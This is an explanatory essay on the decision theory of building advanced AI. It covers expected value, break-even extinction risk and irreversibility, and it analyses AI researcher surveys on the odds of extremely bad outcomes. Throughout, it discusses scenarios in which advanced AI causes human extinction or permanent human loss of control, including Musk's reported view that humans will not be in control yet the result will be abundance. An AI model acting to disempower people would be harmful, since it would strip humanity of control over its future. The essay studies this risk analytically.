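# Can a chance of utopia offset a chance of extinction? Expected value, variance and irreversibility in decisions about advanced AI

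## What does it mean to set a chance of utopia against a chance of extinction?

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence that outperforms humans at almost everything. Many of the people involved think such systems could make everyone rich, and many of them also think the systems could kill everyone. They often give a probability for the bad outcome, which they call "p(doom)". According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use the term to mean literal human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The term *extinction-level outcome* is narrower and covers only human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

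Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, from September 2026, collects several substantial estimates of the risk from AI. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel-winning pioneer of neural networks, has estimated 10 to 20 per cent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Some people with estimates this high want the work stopped. Others accept the risk because they think the good outcome is good enough to make up for it.

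### The argument as Elon Musk makes it

Elon Musk, whose companies include the AI developer SpaceXAI, has put this view bluntly. At a seminar in March 2024, he said he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 per cent. According to The News International, he added, "I think that the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario". He did not explain how he had reached that conclusion.

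Musk kept to the number for about a year. In 2025 he told Senator Ted Cruz that annihilation was 20 per cent likely, maybe 10, within five to ten years, as Damian Reilly reported in The Spectator. He has since avoided giving a figure. When Zanny Minton Beddoes, The Economist's editor-in-chief, put the 10 to 20 per cent to him in July 2026, he replied only that the risk was "not zero". According to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026), he used much the same words in an interview with the American magazine Tablet on 1 December 2026, this time about a superintelligence that gets out of control and destroys all or nearly all of humanity.

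Musk's conclusion has changed less than his estimate. In the July interview transcribed in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said that "perhaps even if there was a stop button, we probably shouldn't press it", because he thought the most likely outcome was incredible abundance for all.

Musk makes two separate claims in that interview. One is that he could not stop AI even if he wanted to. If that is true, he has nothing to decide, and his advice to "enjoy the ride" is only about how to feel. The other claim, about the stop button, is more interesting because it concerns somebody who does have a choice and must weigh the outcomes to make it.

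The reason he gives for leaving the button alone is weaker than it sounds, because a bet can be a bad one even if its most likely outcome is good. Suppose a bet has an 80% chance of winning £10 and a 20% chance of losing £100, the same odds that Musk used to give for AI. Anyone who keeps taking it will lose an average of £12 each time. Whether the positive scenario *outweighs* the negative one depends on the sizes of the two outcomes as well as their chances.

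### Expected value and the break-even risk

The usual way to account for them is to calculate an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The £12 loss above is an expected value, since 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12.

To do the same for AI one needs a scale. Let extinction be worth 0, let the path the world is on today, without advanced AI, be worth 1, and let a very good future with advanced AI be worth 3. These numbers are invented, and the whole argument will turn out to hang on them. Suppose that building advanced AI leads to extinction with a probability of 20 per cent and otherwise to the very good future. Then its expected value is

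0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.4

which is well above the 1 that today's path offers. By this reckoning Musk is right, and by a wide margin.

How high would the risk have to go before he was wrong? Write *p* for the probability of extinction, *U* for the value of the good outcome and *S* for the value of the alternative, here today's path. Building is worth (1 − *p*) × *U*. Set that equal to *S* and solve for *p*:

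break-even risk = 1 − *S*/*U*

If *S* is 1 and *U* is 3, the break-even risk is two thirds, or about 67 per cent. Someone who accepted these values and cared only about expected value should build at a 60 per cent risk of extinction and refuse at 70 per cent.

Rearranged, the formula gives the smallest value of the good future that justifies a given risk, which is *S*/(1 − *p*). At a 20 per cent risk, the good future has to be worth only 1.25, a quarter better than today's path, so someone who makes Musk's argument doesn't need to believe in utopia. Two people who agree on the odds can still disagree about whether to build, because they may value the good future differently. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent, according to Axios, but even at that risk the formula would justify building for someone who valued the good future at more than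 10,000 times as much as today's path.

### What the 3 stands for

Most readers will balk at a 67 per cent risk of extinction, and it matters where exactly they think the argument went wrong.

The 3 may have come from an ordinary quantity, such as wealth, years of life, or the number of happy people. In that case the arithmetic is sound, but the calculation also needs the premise that a one-in-three chance of three times as much is exactly as good as having the original amount for certain. Hardly anyone accepts that about their own money, and a person with a comfortable income would not stake all of it at those odds.

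The other possibility is that the 3 is a *utility*, a number for how good an outcome is, scaled so that a rational agent maximises its expected value. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of such a number. Attitudes to gambles already fix the scale, so no further premise about gambling is needed. Giving the good future a utility of 3 therefore means being willing to run a risk of up to 67 per cent to get it. Someone who would refuse any risk above 5 per cent has a utility for the good future of about 1.05 on the same scale, however rich and long-lived its inhabitants are.

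Saying that the future could be three times as good, or a thousand times, therefore gives no independent support for a high break-even risk. The risk doesn't follow from the multiple if it measures wealth or lifespan, and a multiple of utility already assumes that risk.

Some people reject one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, *continuity*, in this case. Under this condition, if someone prefers the good future to today's path, and today's path to extinction, then some gamble between the good future and extinction must be exactly as good to them as today's path, so a break-even risk exists. A person who would refuse even a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction, however good the alternative, denies this, and no choice of *U* will represent their view. This position is hard to live by, since almost any large undertaking might raise the chance of extinction by some tiny amount.

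### Where to put the zero

The formula 1 − *S*/*U* works only when extinction sits at 0. That is a natural place for it if one thinks that a world without people contains nothing good or bad, but it is a choice, and other choices change how the same bet looks:

| Zero point | Extinction | Today's path | Good future | Building, at 20 per cent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2.4 |
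| Today's path | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| The good future | −3 | −2 | 0 | −0.6 |

In every row, building beats today's path by 1.4 and the break-even risk is 67 per cent. (The version of the formula that works with any zero is (*U* − *S*)/(*U* − *E*), where *E* is the value of extinction.) But the expected value of building is positive in the first two rows and negative in the last, even though all three describe the same world and the same preferences. So the claim that the expected value of AI is positive means nothing until the speaker says what counts as zero. People who say that the good outweighs the bad usually have the middle row in mind, where today's path counts as zero, the chance of a good future contributes +1.6 and the chance of extinction contributes −0.2.

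Adding the same amount to every value leaves the break-even risk unchanged, but changing the value of extinction alone alters it. For someone who thinks extinction is much worse than the absence of any value, and so puts it at −3 rather than 0 while leaving today's path at 1 and the good future at 3, the break-even risk is 33 per cent.

### Describing and deciding

*Netting out* means combining very good and very bad possible outcomes into a single balance, then judging or deciding by that balance alone. People do this for two purposes, and the detail lost matters differently for each.

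People sometimes set a chance of utopia against a chance of extinction to describe the outlook for AI. In surveys, AI researchers tend to give sizeable chances to both very good and very bad outcomes, and a journalist might report from these forecasts that experts are on balance optimistic. Other people make the comparison to decide what to do, arguing that we should build advanced AI because the good outweighs the bad.

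If extinction is worth 0, today's path 1 and a good future 2, a coin flip between extinction and the good future has a balance of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same as today's path continuing for certain. A profession whose members all expect AI to change very little therefore has the same balance as one whose members all expect that coin flip, and as one in which half the members are sure of the good future and half are sure of extinction. Calling all three professions "neutral" would tell readers almost nothing about what their members expect.

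The equality is at least defensible in a decision. If the numbers are utilities, saying that the coin flip and today's path are both worth 1 means that the person choosing doesn't mind which they get. The numbers already account for the spread of outcomes, because that person set them by working out which risks they would take for which outcomes. Anyone who thinks the coin flip is clearly worse has set the 2 too high.

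A common mistake is to treat a description of AI's prospects as enough to decide whether to build it. "Experts are on balance optimistic" may mean only that they consider good outcomes more probable than bad ones, regardless of how good or bad those outcomes would be. Even if the statement accounts for that, it covers only how AI will turn out if people build it. The decision also depends on *S*, how things will turn out if they don't.

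### The case for a single figure

No choice avoids the risk of extinction altogether, which is the best reply to anyone who finds it obscene to put extinction into a sum. In his Tablet interview, as 观察者网 reported it, Musk listed natural disasters and a global thermonuclear war alongside runaway superintelligence. The first two dangers would remain if nobody ever built advanced AI, and so would deaths from diseases that it might have cured. This *background risk* belongs in *S*. If today's path carried a 10 per cent chance of extinction, *S* would fall from 1 to 0.9 and the break-even risk would rise from 67 to 70 per cent.

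Someone therefore has to choose between options that are all dangerous, and choosing means ranking them, even if nobody writes the ranking down. Any consistent ranking of a list of options can be expressed by giving each option a single number. A government that banned advanced AI and refused on principle to do the arithmetic would still have acted as though the risk were above its break-even point. Doing the calculation openly at least lets other people see and challenge the assumptions.

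The defender can use the same reasoning to answer the most popular analogy. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Nobody would board, because a passenger gains very little from a flight. If the trip makes life a tenth of a per cent better, the break-even risk is about one in a thousand, so a one-in-ten risk is absurd. A passenger might reasonably board if the prize were much larger or if their home were on fire. For this reason, the philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers a comparison with risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

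I find no good answer to this as far as it goes.

A fair-minded critic might concede that anyone who must choose needs some ranking of the options, but add that this doesn't show that a sum over three outcomes, each with an invented value, gives the right one.

### What nobody can recover from the 2.4

A person told only that building AI is worth 2.4 and today's path is worth 1 cannot recover the judgements behind those numbers. The first is how the speaker valued the outcomes, including which ones counted as good and which as bad. Musk told Minton Beddoes that humans are unlikely to be in control in ten years' time, any more than chimpanzees would be in charge of humans, yet he calls the likely result an age of abundance. Someone who considers a permanent loss of control nearly as bad as extinction could accept his whole forecast and move most of the probability from the good outcomes to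 the bad ones.

The choice of alternative matters just as much. Musk's stop button is a choice between AI and no AI. A company deciding whether to carry on often faces a different question, because its rivals may build the same thing anyway. Yampolskiy responded to Musk in The News International that uncontrolled superintelligence is equally bad whoever creates it. If a rival would run the same 20 per cent risk for the same prize, the alternative in the formula is worth 2.4 rather than 1, and the break-even risk drops from 67 per cent to 20. That equals the company's own risk, so it gains nothing by building first.

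The calculation also assumes that nobody can change the 20 per cent risk, which Musk himself does not believe. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio (2026) reported that he wants the leading AI companies to meet every week or two to discuss security, and to give competitors a week or two to test any much more advanced model before its launch. If such precautions cut the risk to 10 per cent and had no other downside, building would be worth 2.7. Building at 20 per cent would still beat today's path, but it would be the wrong choice because building with the precautions would be better.

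The 2.4 also doesn't reflect whether people could undo the result. People in a disappointing future worth 0.5 could notice the mistake and try something else, but after extinction nobody would be left to try. An analyst can account for some of this by counting later chances to recover as part of an outcome's value, but the three-outcome sum doesn't include them.

Finally, the sum leaves out who bears the risk and who decided to take it. Minton Beddoes asked Musk whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of blowing up and killing him. He replied, in the transcript *Elon Musk on AI*, "Yes, but you can't do anything about it". He would be risking his own life on the rocket but everybody's with AI, which is why Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The gains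 may also be shared unevenly. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* notes that Musk's decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests", since his companies are building both the AI systems and the robots.

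## What odds do AI researchers give, and what does an average of them hide?

The estimates so far, including Musk's 10 or 20 per cent, come from a handful of prominent people. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers more broadly in 2016 and then every year from 2022 to 2024. It asks people who have published at leading AI venues when they expect AI to reach various milestones and how good or bad they expect the consequences to be.

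AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", presents the results of the 2024 survey round. The 2023 round was larger, with 2,778 respondents, about 15 per cent of those AI Impacts had contacted. Grace, Stewart and colleagues published its results as a preprint in 2024, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2025. The respondents answered in October 2023, and AI has changed a good deal since, so their answers are better evidence of how researchers' hopes and fears relate to each other than of what researchers think today.

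### The five-outcome question

Respondents first assume that *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) will exist at some point. AI Impacts defines this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divide 100 percentage points among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The best is "extremely good", with fast-growing human flourishing as the example, and the worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. The three in between are "on balance good", "on balance bad" and, in the middle, "more or less neutral". Many of the survey's other questions go to a random fraction of the sample, but every respondent gets this one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

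The five options come from a survey that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013. In their *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), the example beside the worst option was "existential catastrophe". Two of the groups they questioned gave good outcomes almost the same total chance but disagreed about how good those outcomes would be. Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence gave them 61 per cent, and a group of the most cited AI researchers gave them 60. The Greek group put about half of its 61 points on "extremely good", while the most cited researchers put only a third of their 60 there.

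Respondents to the AI Impacts question had to assume that HLMI will exist, so their answers can supply something like *p*, the chance of extinction in the break-even formula, but not *S*, the value of the path without advanced AI. The question also does not specify how people build HLMI. A respondent who gave the worst outcome 5 per cent may have assumed that companies and governments would take the danger seriously, and might have said 20 per cent without that assumption.

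HLMI is also a lower bar than the superintelligence that Musk talks about, but the median respondent in 2023 saw a 60 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI.

Respondents give a probability for each of the five labelled outcomes, but they don't say how much worse an extremely bad outcome would be than an on-balance bad one. They also decide for themselves which futures belong under each label, and they may decide differently. Two researchers who shared Musk's forecast of abundance without human control might disagree about whether it was extremely good or extremely bad. Still, when AI Impacts asked directly about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the medians were close to those for "extremely bad", so most respondents probably had outcomes that severe in mind.

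### Optimists who fear catastrophe

In 2023, 68.3 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and Grace and colleagues call them net optimists. Even a researcher who put 51 per cent on "on balance good" and 49 per cent on "extremely bad" would count as a net optimist.

Of the net optimists, 48.4 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 58.6 per cent of the net pessimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good ones. Among all respondents, 64 per cent gave some probability to both extremes.

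These figures imply that about a third of all respondents (0.683 × 0.484 ≈ 0.33) were net optimists who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Overall, 57.8 per cent of respondents gave such outcomes at least that chance, so more than half of the researchers who saw a substantial risk of catastrophe were net optimists.

AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives the average probabilities from 2022 for five outcomes, from best to worst, as 24, 26, 18, 17 and 14 per cent (they add up to 99 because of rounding). The two good outcomes got 50 per cent and the two bad ones 31 per cent, but the best and worst together got only 38 per cent. The three outcomes in the middle, which a straight bet between utopia and extinction leaves out, got 61 per cent.

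Researchers gave the worst outcome an average chance of 14 per cent, but they disagree widely with one another, and many are also unsure themselves. Some 48 per cent gave it a chance of 10 per cent or more, and 9 per cent gave it at least an even chance. The first figure would have been 100 per cent if they had all held the average view, and only 14 per cent if some had been certain of the outcome and the rest had ruled it out.

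AI Impacts has shown individual answers since its first survey. *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) includes a chart with one column for each of 355 researchers, divided to show the probability that person gave each outcome. An average would replace these with a single column that might match nobody's opinion.

### What a median of 5 per cent means

The most quoted result from these surveys is that the median researcher gives extremely bad outcomes a 5 per cent chance. This means that at least half of the researchers put the chance at 5 per cent or higher. It does not mean that 5 per cent of researchers expect doom, which, as AI Impacts points out, would be much less alarming. In 2023, 38 per cent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance, and one in ten gave them at least a 25 per cent chance.

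The mean that year was 9 per cent, higher than the median because a few very high answers raise a mean much more than a median. Five people who answered 0, 2, 5, 10 and 28 per cent would have the same mean and median as the survey, and nobody could tell from those two figures that one of them had answered 28.

A median can also stay the same while opinion changes. Almost all of the questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) were identical to those in the earlier rounds, so the answers are easy to compare. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between 2016 and 2022, the share of researchers who gave such outcomes at least a 50 per cent chance tripled, from 3 to 9 per cent. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share of researchers who gave at least a 10 per cent chance fell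 from 48 to 38 per cent.

The median probability researchers gave to extremely good outcomes fell from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in 2022, and was still 10 per cent in 2023. The median for extremely bad outcomes did not rise over the same period.

### Turning the odds into a verdict

Suppose a journalist wants a single figure for how optimistic AI researchers are. The obvious method is to score the five outcomes +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, multiply each score by its average probability and add up the results. With the 2022 averages, this gives

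0.24 × 2 + 0.26 × 1 + 0.18 × 0 − 0.17 × 1 − 0.14 × 2 = +0.29

The journalist might then report that researchers are mildly optimistic.

Those scores make human extinction only twice as bad as an outcome that is bad on balance, and only as bad as rapid growth in human flourishing is good. Many people would score extinction much lower. If the worst outcome scores −10 and everything else stays the same, the total is −0.83, and the journalist would have to describe the same researchers as pessimistic, even though their forecasts haven't changed.

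The other four outcomes contribute +0.57, so the total turns negative once the worst outcome scores below about −4.1 (0.57 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 4.1). People with ordinary views could fall on either side of that threshold. Someone might score extinction at −3, today's path at 1 and a very good future at 3. Measured from today's path, extinction is then −4 and the good future is +2. If the middle outcomes keep their scores, the total is +0.01, which is almost zero. Someone who instead scores extinction at 0, and an on-balance bad future halfway between extinction and today's path, gets a total of about +0.5.

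An optimist could fairly object that +2 is too low for the best outcome if the worst can score −10. Let the best outcome score *G* and the worst −*B*, and leave the other three at +1, 0 and −1. The total is then

0.24*G* − 0.14*B* + 0.09

If *G* and *B* are equal, this is positive however large they are, because researchers on average gave the best outcome more probability than the worst. It is negative only if *B* exceeds about 1.7*G* + 0.6. When the scores for the extremes are large, the sign therefore depends on whether extinction is more than about 1.7 times as bad as the best outcome is good. The survey did not include that question, so readers have to combine the researchers' probabilities with their own values.

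Grace and colleagues charted 800 of the 2023 answers in order of optimism, sorting respondents by a weighted sum of their probabilities. That is a reasonable way to make a chart legible, but a heavier weight on extinction would have moved some respondents from the optimistic end towards the pessimistic end.

The same arithmetic can make very different people look alike. Here are two imaginary researchers beside the 2022 averages:

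| | Researcher A | Researcher B | 2022 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 0% | 50% | 24% |
| On balance good | 30% | 0% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 70% | 15% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 0% | 35% | 14% |
| Total if the worst outcome scores −2 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Total if the worst outcome scores −10 | +0.30 | −2.50 | −0.83 |

Researcher A thinks AI will probably make little difference and may do some good. Researcher B thinks it will probably be either wonderful or catastrophic. Under the first scoring, they are equally optimistic, and both match the profession as a whole. Under the second, B's total falls far below zero, while A's stays the same because A gave the worst outcome no chance.

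If B had instead put 50 per cent on each extreme, the first scoring would have given 0, the score for a neutral effect, even though B would have given a neutral effect no chance.

### What optimists want done

AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they didn't have to worry that slowing down would only let a rival get ahead.

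| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In total, 34.7 per cent of respondents preferred slower progress and 38.4 per cent preferred faster, but the most common single answer was "somewhat slower". Either side could therefore cite the results in its favour.

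Far fewer people wanted AI to speed up than thought it would probably turn out well. Even if everyone who preferred faster progress was a net optimist, more than four in ten net optimists must have preferred the current speed or something slower. A researcher who thinks that the chance of an extremely bad outcome is 10 per cent, and that slower progress would cut it to 5 per cent, can expect AI to go well and still want it to arrive later. Another optimist, who thinks that delay would hold up new medicines without improving safety, can reasonably want it sooner.

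Grace noted after the 2016 survey that even people who think an extremely bad outcome is very likely don't necessarily support safety research, since they may think the situation is hopeless.

Most respondents supported AI safety research, which AI Impacts defined as work mainly aimed at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than making them more capable. In 2023, 70 per cent said that society should give it a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016. With a majority that large, more than half of the net optimists must have agreed.

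Respondents who supported safety research did not necessarily share every public fear about AI. When AI Impacts asked how far people's concerns about future risks came from misunderstandings of AI research, 55 per cent answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Yet most AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. Researchers can think the public worries about the wrong things, or for the wrong reasons, and still see a serious danger.

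Support among AI researchers for slower development may have grown since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 34.7 per cent preferred slower progress, but stopping was not offered as an answer, so the different options may explain some of the gap.

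## How far can these estimates be trusted, and how should different people's numbers be combined?

The break-even formula requires a single figure for *p*, the probability of extinction, but the surveys offer thousands of conflicting figures from people who may not be good at this kind of forecast.

### The same question in different words

Besides the question about five outcomes, AI Impacts asked nearly every respondent in 2023 one of three direct questions, chosen at random. All three were about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but with different causes or periods.

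| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, but respondents gave a higher probability to extinction from losing control of advanced AI than to extinction from AI advances in general. Extinction from loss of control cannot be the more probable of the two, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

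The means are also higher than the 9 per cent from the five-outcome question. If today's path is worth 1, a good future must be worth at least 1.10 to offset a 9 per cent risk, and at least 1.24 to offset a 19.4 per cent risk.

Wording had a larger effect on dates. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI, which AI Impacts defines by tasks, by 2047. For automating every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

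Grace and colleagues also cite an extreme case from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others, in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. When the question included the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A millionfold drop would turn 5 per cent into one in 20 million.

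AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents had such small probabilities in mind. Someone whose real guess was 0.0001 per cent, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5, and many respondents entered far more than 5. AI Impacts also knew of only one study that had found the effect. The lower answers are not obviously better either, since a list of rare events might pull people's guesses down and a scale from 0 to 100 might pull them up. Still, a person whose estimate can move that far probably had no definite number in mind.

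### Who answers

In 2023, 15 per cent of the researchers contacted took part, and 57.8 per cent of those gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance. The share of all contacted researchers who held that view could therefore be as low as 9 per cent, if none of the non-respondents held it, or as high as 94 per cent, if all of them did. To narrow the range, we need some reason to think that the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

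Some researchers doubt that the surveys behind these estimates are reliable. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read one survey's questions and declined to take part. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the questions raise extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suspects that the respondents are disproportionately junior people, who have less email to deal with.

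Scientific American also reports that AI Impacts has taken money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has come to see AI as a threat to humanity's survival.

AI Impacts replied to such charges in October 2025. Its invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and offered respondents $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent finished the survey. About 15 per cent of the people who looked at the questions answered none, as Dietterich did. Even if all of them had answered and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 per cent, 49 per cent of the enlarged group would still have put it at 5 per cent or more, so the median would hardly have moved.

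The results could still be skewed by who opened the survey, since worried researchers might have been keener to do so. Respondents who had given the social impact of smarter-than-human machines little or very little thought are unlikely to have opened it out of worry, and their median on the extinction questions was 5 per cent, the same as the whole sample's. Those who had thought about it a lot or a great deal had a median of 9 per cent, perhaps because thinking about the risk makes people worry, or because worried people think about it more.

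At least one other difference in who replied may have lowered the survey's extinction estimates. People who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to answer than others, and those who did answer gave higher estimates.

These arguments support the median better than the mean. Suppose that one respondent in ten took part only because they were very worried about AI, and answered 60 per cent. Removing their answers would barely change the median, but those answers would contribute 6 percentage points to the mean.

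Dietterich also objected that respondents must assume in some questions that HLMI will exist. That is true of the five-outcome question but not of the three extinction questions, whose answers were no lower. His objection that most respondents aren't doing a careful risk analysis is stronger. AI Impacts regards the answers as rough estimates, and thinks they are often a better reason to study the risk properly than to act on the exact numbers.

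### Other groups, other numbers

Organisers of other surveys recruited different kinds of people and asked them somewhat different questions.

| Group | Date | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
| Specialists in a forecasting tournament | June–October 2022 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% | – |
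| 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, no cause named | 25% | 34.1% |
| 89 people at a public talk, before it began | March 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The 59 leaders were attending a meeting about existential risk and had agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. People who think the danger is small seldom make a career of preventing it, so such a group would probably give high estimates whether or not the true risk was high. Even so, their answers ran from 5 to 95 per cent. Some distinguished between the question's two outcomes, extinction and permanent disempowerment. One put extinction below 10 per cent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the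 future bad.

The public talk, at Harvard, was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and was given by Soares, who co-wrote the book. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) adapted AI Impacts' question for the audience, adding an assumption about unimpeded companies. An hour of talk and discussion raised the audience's mean estimate by about 6 points, but it had started about 34 points above the AI researchers' mean. Much of that gap probably arose because people chose to attend a talk about a book with such a title, though the added assumption and two more years of AI progress may also have contributed.

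According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together specialists in relevant fields and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The organisers offered incentives for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, most of all about AI. After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 per cent of estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

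Accuracy so far gives no reason to prefer either group's view of 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that they did about equally well overall.

The same organisers have since set up LEAP, a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public who regularly make forecasts about AI. Its first three rounds, in 2025, covered AI's progress and its effects on work, science and society rather than extinction, so they don't give a value for *p*. Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than forecasts of extinction, and some have already turned out to predict much slower progress than occurred. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest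 for school students, more than ten years earlier than forecasters had predicted.

People who misjudge the speed of AI progress may still judge its dangers correctly. But anyone who estimated a low risk because they expected to have decades to make AI safe has reason to revise that estimate.

A larger sample does not remove selection bias. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 53 per cent more AI researchers in 2025 than AI Impacts had in 2023, but only 4 per cent of those contacted responded. This comparison comes from AI Impacts, which has an interest in it.

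### Uncertainty and disagreement

An average estimate of 10 per cent can come from a group in which everyone says 10 per cent, or from one in which half say 0 and half say 20. Someone who trusts all the members equally and has to decide today can use 10 per cent in either case. But if the decision can wait, a split is a reason to ask questions first, because some members may have evidence that the others lack, or may be making an assumption that the others reject. For example, the half who said 0 may expect governments to stop any dangerous project in time, and that expectation can be investigated.

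Grace and colleagues infer from the spread of answers in their survey that there is no strong evidence, understood by all experts, that catastrophe is either certain or implausible. Sharing evidence may not be enough to resolve the disagreement, because four months of discussion in the tournament should have brought out any decisive fact that either side held. The most and least worried forecasters also agreed to a surprising extent on 45 shorter-run indicators, so events in the next few years may not show which group is right.

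Profession also explains little of the disagreement. On LEAP's questions about AI progress, people within each profession disagreed widely. Only 7.8 per cent of the comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5 per cent.

One person's estimate can hide a similar split. Someone who says 10 per cent may have no idea whether AI is easy to control, with almost no risk, or hard to control, with a risk of 20 per cent.

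### Averaging 1 per cent and 50 per cent

Suppose that one adviser puts the risk at 1 per cent and another puts it at 50. Their *arithmetic mean* is 25.5 per cent. A popular alternative is the *geometric mean of odds*, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The advisers' odds are 1/99 and 1. Multiply them and take the square root, because there are two advisers:

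√(1/99 × 1) ≈ 0.1005

Odds of 0.1005 correspond to a probability of 0.1005/1.1005, or about 9 per cent.

The difference between the two means can decide whether to build. If the good future is worth 1.25 and today's path is worth 1, the break-even risk is 20 per cent, so someone who uses the arithmetic mean should refuse to build and someone who uses the geometric mean should go ahead.

People who favour the geometric mean of odds point out that the arithmetic mean almost ignores differences between small probabilities. If the first adviser had said one in a million instead of 1 per cent, an estimate ten thousand times lower, the arithmetic mean would have fallen only from 25.5 to 25 per cent. In two large tests on past forecasts, the geometric mean was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median. It suits forecasters who have all considered much the same evidence and whose differences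 are mostly noise. However, a single forecaster who answers exactly 0 brings the combined estimate to 0, whatever the others think.

The arithmetic mean suits a case in which one adviser is right and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it, using the example of a person who hears 1 per cent from one expert and 10 per cent from another and cannot tell whom to trust. In the case of 1 and 50 per cent, suppose that each adviser is equally likely to be right. If extinction is worth 0 and the good future is worth *U*, the expected value of building is

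0.5 × 0.99*U* + 0.5 × 0.50*U* = 0.745*U*

which is exactly what a risk of 25.5 per cent gives. An expected-value calculation therefore needs the arithmetic mean of the probabilities that the decision maker takes seriously, each weighted by how likely it is to be right. The geometric mean can still help at an earlier stage, for combining the forecasts of people who share a theory of how AI will develop. The arithmetic mean then combines the results for the rival theories.

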